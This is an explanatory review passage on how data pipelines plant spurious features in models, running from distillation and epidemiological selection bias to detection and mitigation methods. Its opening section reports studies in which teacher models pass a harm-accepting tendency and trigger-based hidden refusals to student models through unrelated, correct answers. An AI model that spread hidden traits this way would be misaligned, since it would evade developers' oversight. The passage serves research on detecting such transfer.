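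A student can also pick up tendencies that have nothing to do with the task. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios written by Claude Fable 5 to train two versions of Qwen3-32B, one to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it reach its objective, and the other to avoid the risk. On a test of such decisions, the first version avoided harm in 25% of cases, the second in 56%, and the original model in 51%.

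Both teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions, all unrelated to safety. The researchers kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could answer. They trained each student on one teacher's answers, using different base models for the students than for the teachers. Qwen2.5-7B students avoided harm in 59% of cases when trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and in 31% when trained on the harm-accepting teacher's. For Granite-4.1-8B students, the figures were 52% and 28%.

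The researchers looked for the words responsible for the difference. At each position in an answer, they checked whether the other teacher would have continued with a different token (a word or part of a word). The teachers disagreed at only about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". The table shows the percentage-point gap in harm avoidance between the two kinds of student when the researchers excluded some positions from training.

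| Student | Nothing ignored | Random positions ignored | Positions of disagreement ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

These few positions therefore accounted for much of the effect, but not all of it. The effect also persisted when a third model reworded the answers. A gap of 7 to 9 points appeared even when the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them.

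The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and one of their students showed hardly any difference. The teachers' attitude to harmful requests didn't pass on consistently. Tang and Yen also built their teachers to differ sharply, so an accidental quirk might have less influence.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models on questions from GPQA, a science test, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained student models from the same family on those numbers. The students' GPQA scores rose by an average of 3.17 points. For one student, the team also tried numbers from a teacher that had not been trained on GPQA. These raised the student's score by 2.02 points, compared with 3.54 for numbers from the GPQA-trained teacher. The difference is three questions out of 198, which could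 easily be chance.

The evidence is better for ARC-Challenge, another science test. The same student gained 6.3 points with numbers from a teacher trained on ARC's practice questions, but lost 2.6 points with numbers from the untrained teacher. Two students from the Gemma family gained almost nothing, so the effect isn't general.

Students hardly ever picked up a hidden behavior that needs a trigger from the teacher's text. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained certain words. The teachers refused at least 99% of these requests, but students trained on their text refused at most 3%. When students instead learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, their refusal rate reached 85.5%. This is probably because a trigger has no effect on text where it doesn't appear, whereas a general tendency slightly changes word choice everywhere.

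This pathway can therefore add something that was in no human source. People wrote many of the questions that Tang and Yen used, and the answers were correct by human standards, but the pattern in the wording and the attitude to risk that went with it came from the teacher model. The marks that filtered web collections leave in a model's text could presumably reach other models in the same way.

A teacher's wording is a planted feature only in a loose sense. It appears in every answer in the student's data, so it doesn't help predict which answers are right. The student learns it because training rewards imitation of the whole text, including parts that don't affect whether the answer is correct.

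### One diagram or a list of names?

One response to these examples is to add new names to the medical list, and another is to replace the list with a general account of how selection creates associations. Some epidemiologists have long preferred a general account. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, showed that many biases with separate names, such as volunteer bias and nonresponse bias, have the same causal structure, in which selection into the analysis is a collider.

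They also showed that one name can refer to two different problems. Suppose researchers want to know whether a factory chemical shortens lives. If they follow only people who are still at work, they may miss those the chemical made too ill to continue, which is a selection problem. If they compare the workers with the general public, the workers may live longer because healthy people are more likely to get such jobs. This is confounding, in which a common cause produces the association. Epidemiologists have called both problems "healthy worker bias", and they also use "referral bias" for two different steps.

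A reading list from the Society for Epidemiologic Research (2017) notes that not all authors separate selection from confounding so firmly. In machine learning, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces all sampling-induced correlations to selection bias "at a high level". It divides these correlations into accidental and intentional ones, such as those an attacker plants by tampering with the data. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* suggests that selection bias may also explain the crowdworkers' patterns.

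Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out what this would mean. They imagine a writer who draws examples from an ideal population in which no single word gives away the label. If a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, the writer rejects the example with probability r and draws again. With two equally common labels, 1 − r wrongly labelled examples survive for every rightly labelled one, so:

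share of the word's examples with the "right" label = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is 67% if r is 0.5 and 91% if r is 0.9. These figures follow from the odds formula with a selection ratio of 1 / (1 − r). As the formula implies, collecting more sentences from the same writers won't remove the pattern.

SNLI has three labels, so the formula becomes 1 / (3 − 2r). In the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak used, 93% of the hypotheses with the word "Nobody" were contradictions, which gives an r of about 0.96. But the workers knew the label first and chose a word to suit it, rather than writing many sentences with "Nobody" and throwing most of them away. Gardner and colleagues say their model approximates the result and isn't meant to describe how people write.

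A causal diagram can represent all the examples in this section without a selection variable. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, define a shortcut feature as one whose causal path to the target is at least partly different where people use the model. They draw three such structures, none of which involves selection, although they accept that colliders could produce others. Two of the three fit the examples here.

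| Example | How the link arose | Causal structure |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody" in contradictions | A worker received the label and chose words to suit it | The target influences the feature |
| Coin at the end of the level | One design rule fixed the place of both | Common cause |
| Teacher's wording in correct answers | The same model produced the answer and the wording | Common cause |

Making examples can still be treated as selection if we imagine a population of all the examples that someone could have made. CoinRun's designers then "selected" the levels with the coin at the end. This view can be useful because it suggests adding the missing levels, which worked. But the imagined population also contains levels with a blue coin, with no wall or with a character that starts on the right, and the diagram doesn't show which of these matter. In medicine, the patients who come to the clinic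 determine which cases matter, whereas developers who make examples have to decide for themselves where they want the model to work. Bellamy and colleagues' definition has the advantage of requiring them to do so.

A single diagram with a selection variable covers every case only if "selection" includes creating the data. A broader causal account does cover every case, but names for the different kinds of planted feature are still needed, because whoever draws the diagram has to know what to include. Someone who knows only the general theory may not think to ask for the writers' instructions, as someone who has heard of annotation artefacts would.

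The medical names are less helpful here and could mislead. Developers who mistook SNLI's problem for spectrum bias might ask the same workers for less clear-cut pairs, and the workers would probably show the same writing habits in the harder sentences.

The other claimed advantage of naming biases is that it helps investigators predict the direction of the error. For example, an investigator who recognises partial verification bias knows, before seeing any data, whether each accuracy figure will be too high or too low. Causal diagrams can sometimes help in the same way. Hernán's page at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health lists work on using them to predict the direction of confounding.

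For SNLI and CoinRun, it is easy to predict with either approach that a test made in the same way as the training data will make the model look better than it is. For distillation, neither approach is enough, and an investigator would have to test the teacher. Tang and Yen's student models became more or less willing to accept harm depending on which teacher had written their answers, even though both sets of answers were correct.

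## How can planted features be found and prevented?

Developers can look for planted features before they train a model, make the training less sensitive to them, or test the finished model for them. Each approach requires some knowledge of how the data were collected. For most methods, developers must also have a particular feature in mind and know which examples have it.

### Scoring the attributes in a dataset

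*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced G-AUDIT, which checks a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. It needs recorded attributes for each example, such as the patient's age, the hospital or the year, and gives each attribute two scores. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. Detectability is how well a trained network can predict the attribute from the image, text or table that the diagnostic model will take as input. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut.

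Utility is based on mutual information:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the attribute A. In the hypothetical group of 1,000 people, the mark on the X-ray has a utility of zero, because it is equally common among the ill and the healthy. Among the 500 people who reached the training data, the uncertainty about illness is 0.47 bits, and knowing who has the mark removes 0.21 of them. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for the number of categories, so its scores are not plain bits.)

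Detectability is harder to measure because a network might guess the hospital just by recognising a disease that is common there. So when the disease affects the image, Drenkow and colleagues train separate networks on images from ill and healthy patients.

They first applied the method to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions labelled benign or malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
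| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes have nothing to do with cancer, but they can indicate which clinic or camera an image came from. The team had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the original size must have left other traces in the images.

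The second dataset contained 5,201 passages from medical notes, labelled for language that stigmatises patients. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. The third dataset was a table of 34,386 intensive care patients, used to predict who would die. Its most detectable attributes included missing measurements and the use of a ventilator, which reflect doctors' decisions.

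To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an artificial mark that a network could always detect, then tested networks on data where the mark's link with the label was reversed. When the mark was as informative as the riskiest real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2 on both the skin and the intensive care data. This is close to a worst case, since links seldom reverse completely in practice, but it shows that a utility of only 0.05 can matter.

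G-AUDIT can't determine whether using an attribute is legitimate. For example, a ventilator is a trace of treatment but also a real sign of severe illness, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether a model should use it. The method also scores attributes one at a time, so it would miss two that predict the label only in combination.

Records can also be missing or wrong. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) found that a field describing each X-ray gave the direction of the view for only 56.5% of images, and that 2.9% of those entries would have labelled a side view as a frontal one. Their software can estimate such properties from the image itself. It also erases printed text. In tests, it removed all the text from 88.5% of images, and another 8.9% had none. But erasing text does not remove differences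 in brightness and contrast, which networks trained on COVID-19 X-rays could still use.

### Networks trained to find one shortcut

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found a way to look for a feature that nobody had recorded. They took 46,894 X-rays from patients with no findings, randomly split them into two groups, and altered the sharpness of one group. A network trained to tell the groups apart could learn only sharpness, because the images showed no disease. The researchers trained a second kind of network on contrast in the same way.

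The researchers then tested these "shortcut detectives" on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the cases and non-cases came from the same hospitals and months. To pass, the detectives had to do no better than chance at separating the two classes in the original images, and had to separate them almost perfectly after the researchers deliberately altered one class. They passed both tests, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56 on the original images.

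Zhang and colleagues then applied the detectives to four other COVID-19 datasets.

| Dataset | AUC from sharpness | AUC from contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, clearly contained both shortcuts. The researchers conclude that the other three datasets, which medical professionals had curated, contained neither. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because some of the small differences from 0.5 are statistically clear, but any shortcut in those datasets must be far weaker than those in COVIDx.

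A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on new COVIDx images and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. A network trained on a similar number of Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 on Henry Ford data and 0.75 to 0.79 on the other datasets.

The comparison also supports collecting cases and non-cases from the same hospitals over the same period to prevent planted features. This removes most differences between sources, including those nobody has thought of. Developers have to understand the pathway, but they don't need a list of features. This method can't remove traces that arise within a hospital, such as chest drains or a separate scanner for urgent patients.

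Artificial examples need the same care. The contrast-based detector could almost perfectly tell real X-rays from ones generated by another model, even though the generated images looked convincing. If developers added generated images to only one class, contrast would become a planted feature.

### Balancing the groups during training

If the examples already exist, developers can give some of them more weight. In the selected data from the hypothetical group, 45 ill and 45 healthy people have the mark, while 5 ill and 405 healthy people do not. Counting each marked person 9 times and each unmarked ill person 81 times gives four groups of 405, so the mark no longer predicts illness. The predicted risks then need correcting, because half of the weighted patients are ill.

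This requires a record of who has the mark, and every group must contain at least some people. As with unchecked patients, large weights let the chance traits of a few people influence the model. Five people now account for a quarter of the total weight, and if four of them happen to have pacemakers, the model may learn that a pacemaker is a sign of illness.

### Separating features inside the model

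Another approach is to change what the network represents. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways to do this. Most of them reduce each image to four numbers, two for predicting the target and two for predicting the suspected feature. Training then minimises

classification error + λ × dependence between the two pairs

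where λ sets how strongly to penalise any overlap. The researchers tried three measures of dependence: distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They also tried adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to predict the suspected feature from the network's representation, and the network learns to make it fail.

The three tasks were to classify handwritten digits as low or high, find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and find deposits called drusen in scans of the retina. The suspected features were, in the same order, the thickness of the writing, the patient's sex and an artificial filter applied to the scans. The feature matched the target in 95% of training examples but only 5% of examples in the test shown here, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

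| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Balancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| MMD and balancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

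Müller and Berens recommend combining balancing with distance correlation. The combination clearly helped on the retinal scans, but on the other two tasks it beat balancing alone by only 0.01. Mutual information without balancing did about as well, but it took 501 minutes on the digits, compared with 3 minutes for the combination.

On the chest X-rays, distance correlation and MMD did no better than chance when used alone, and MMD also made the network worse on the ordinary test images (0.74, compared with 0.79 with no remedy). The researchers suggest that MMD is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler reason may be that their formula measures whether the two pairs of numbers have the same distribution, and two identical pairs would pass despite being completely dependent. On the handwritten digits, with MMD and balancing, the numbers meant for classifying the digits also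 revealed the thickness of the writing 98% of the time, compared with 80% with no remedy.

Accuracy doesn't show whether the network has discarded the suspected feature. After balancing alone, a simple classifier could still identify a patient's sex 67% of the time from the numbers meant to encode the disease. With distance correlation added, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

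All these experiments involved one known feature with two possible values. A network that can no longer use one shortcut may start using another, as Müller and Berens acknowledge.

### Testing the finished model

Matched test sets, like the one on which the New York hip-fracture model did no better than chance, can't account for variables that nobody recorded. Matching can also remove some of the real evidence of disease, as it would if every pneumonia patient were matched with a patient without pneumonia whose lungs were equally white.

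Removing a link from the test data may also be a weaker test than reversing it. On the chest X-rays, Müller and Berens's network trained without a remedy had an AUC of 0.79 both on the ordinary test set and on one where sex and disease were unrelated. Comparing those two scores would not have revealed the problem, which became obvious only when the link was reversed and the AUC fell to 0.46.

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a suspected feature is to change only that feature and see whether the output changes, as researchers did with X-ray markers and chatbot answers. This doesn't require records, but testers have to know which feature to check and be able to change it without changing anything else. That is hard for sharpness, because blurring an X-ray may also blur the signs of disease. Editing can also leave traces, so a good test compares the results with those from harmless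 edits of a similar size.

Testing a model on data from an outside source can reveal a problem before anyone has identified the feature behind it. The fall from 1.00 to about 0.6 in the COVIDx example would have been a clear warning even if nobody had thought of contrast. But the fall alone doesn't identify the cause, and a shortcut that works in both the training data and the outside data may cause no fall.

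### What medical researchers have to report

Medical reviewers can look for these problems without access to the data by using *QUADAS-2*, the University of Bristol's standard tool for judging the risk of bias in a study of a diagnostic test. They check whether the study enrolled consecutive or random patients, whether it recruited cases and non-cases separately, and whether it excluded people it shouldn't have. They also check whether every patient got a reference standard, whether it was the same one for everyone, and whether the people applying it knew the result of the test being studied. They draw a diagram of how patients moved through the study.

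If some patients went unchecked, reviewers can't judge the bias from the number of unchecked patients alone. *Updating QUADAS*, by Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, explains that reviewers also need to know those patients' test results and whether the analysis left the patients out, counted them as healthy or made a correction.

STARD is a checklist for researchers reporting diagnostic accuracy studies. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains its 30 items. They include who was eligible, how and where the researchers found those people, how severe the disease was, and what other conditions the people without the disease had. A study can follow STARD and still be biased, but readers will be able to see why.

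Both tools have newer versions. In QUADAS-3 (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), reviewers describe an ideal trial before they judge the real ones. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added or modified 18 items for tests that use AI. The *STARD-AI checklist* covers who labelled the data, which devices captured it, how the developers processed it, and which exclusions applied to patients and which to individual pieces of data.

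### The same questions for general models

No medical checklist was written for web pages or chatbot ratings, but most of the questions have close equivalents. A possible version follows.

| Medical question | Web corpus | Preference dataset | Reinforcement-learning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was eligible? | Which pages could the crawler reach, and when? | Who could give ratings, and in which conversations? | Which kinds of task could a verifier check? |
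| Who was excluded? | What share of each topic, dialect and region did each filter remove? | Which raters, questions and answers did developers drop? | Which tasks did developers drop for their pass rate or for having no answer? |
| How varied were the cases and non-cases? | How much ordinary conversation is there, and how much text by outsiders? | Which models wrote the answers, and how did the paired answers differ? | How many tasks are impossible or lack necessary information? |
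| Who was checked? | Which pages did people read, and how did they choose them? | Which answers did raters look up, and how did developers count unrated ones? | What share of accepted and rejected attempts did people audit? |
| How were they checked? | Which texts served as the filter's example of quality? | What instructions and sources did raters have? | How often does the verifier accept wrong answers or reject correct ones? |

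Excluding data plants a feature when the exclusion depends on the feature and the target together. Developers would need to report exclusion rates for combinations of a feature and a target, such as the shares of accurate and of inaccurate pages that a filter removes in each dialect, because total exclusions wouldn't show this dependence.

The medical lists also lack questions about examples made from scratch. Developers would need to say who or what wrote them, what instructions the writers had, and which details were the same in every example. Answering the last question could have revealed that the coin was always at the end of the level.

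Developers disclose much less than this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 41, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The previous year's average was 58, though the researchers changed many of the indicators in between. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that they tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquired the data and what it contains. Some companies published little about major models. For example, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

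Even a high score would leave many of the questions in the table unanswered. The indicators cover a developer's largest data sources, its processing methods and its mix of languages and subjects. A company could disclose all of this without saying whose pages its filters remove.

Some 2026 reports give more detail about single steps, such as *UI-Mate* on testing verifiers and *CharacterFlywheel* on thumbs-up ratings. They answer a few of the questions, but cover particular projects rather than the whole pathway behind a leading general model.

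### Finding features that nobody has named

These methods are hard to apply to general models, mainly because most of them require someone to name the suspected feature and record it. Hospital records list the scanner and the ward, but web pages don't come labeled with the writer's dialect or the score a filter gave them. The number of features someone might suspect is also practically unlimited.

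Looking inside the model doesn't automatically solve this, because people may still have to choose what to look for, as they do in the two methods described here. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method for reward models that uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. Researchers write pairs of answers that differ in format, find the features that respond to the difference, and suppress them. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a related method that learns which internal patterns correspond to length, sycophancy or confidence.

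*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that choice for text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a short program, such as one that checks whether a sentence contains "never". The method runs these programs on the whole dataset and keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.

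The method then tests whether the trained classifier uses the pattern, since a classifier doesn't necessarily use every pattern in its data. A second language model removes the pattern with a small edit, and a third checks that the meaning relevant to the label is unchanged. If the edit makes the classifier less likely to give the label associated with the pattern, the classifier was using the pattern.

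Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI's sentence pairs. BERT relied on 9 of the 10 patterns the method selected, and RoBERTa on 6. Balancing the training data on the confirmed patterns improved accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on a test designed so that such shortcuts fail. On a separate task, detecting toxic comments, balancing did as well for the worst-affected group as a method that used human labels of the groups mentioned in the comments.

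This is the strongest result here for unnamed features, but the shortcuts in MultiNLI are well known, and the language model that suggested the patterns may have read about them. The researchers also found patterns in reward-model preference data, but didn't test whether a reward model uses them. And a short program can't easily describe a subtle tendency in wording like the one that passed from teacher models to their students.

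Similar methods exist for images and sound. *S²COPE* (2026) reports a test on 29,967 skin images, in which coloured calibration patches are associated with benign lesions. The method produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" without being given information about the patches. Of the images it flagged, 95.5% contained a patch, and it found 83.4% of all the images with patches. Adding a patch made the original classifier miss 74.9% of the cancers it had previously detected. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained the classifier, the figure was still 59.9%. The process wasn't fully automatic, because the researchers used labels of the patches to decide which descriptions to filter on.

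*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which researchers planted five features in sound recordings and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The paper's method clearly identified three of the four and described the other, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms, but a test with five features can't show how often it would raise them among thousands.

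*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) presents a method that traces how concepts connect inside an image model. It looks for concepts that the model relies on to recognise an object but that rarely appear with that object in an unbiased setting. The paper gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. To apply this criterion, developers need to know what an unbiased setting looks like, and they are often unsure.

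A search that finds one shortcut can still miss another. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that when a network learns two shortcuts, a measure of each feature's availability fails to detect the one learned later. Developers who remove a shortcut therefore need to retrain the model and search again.
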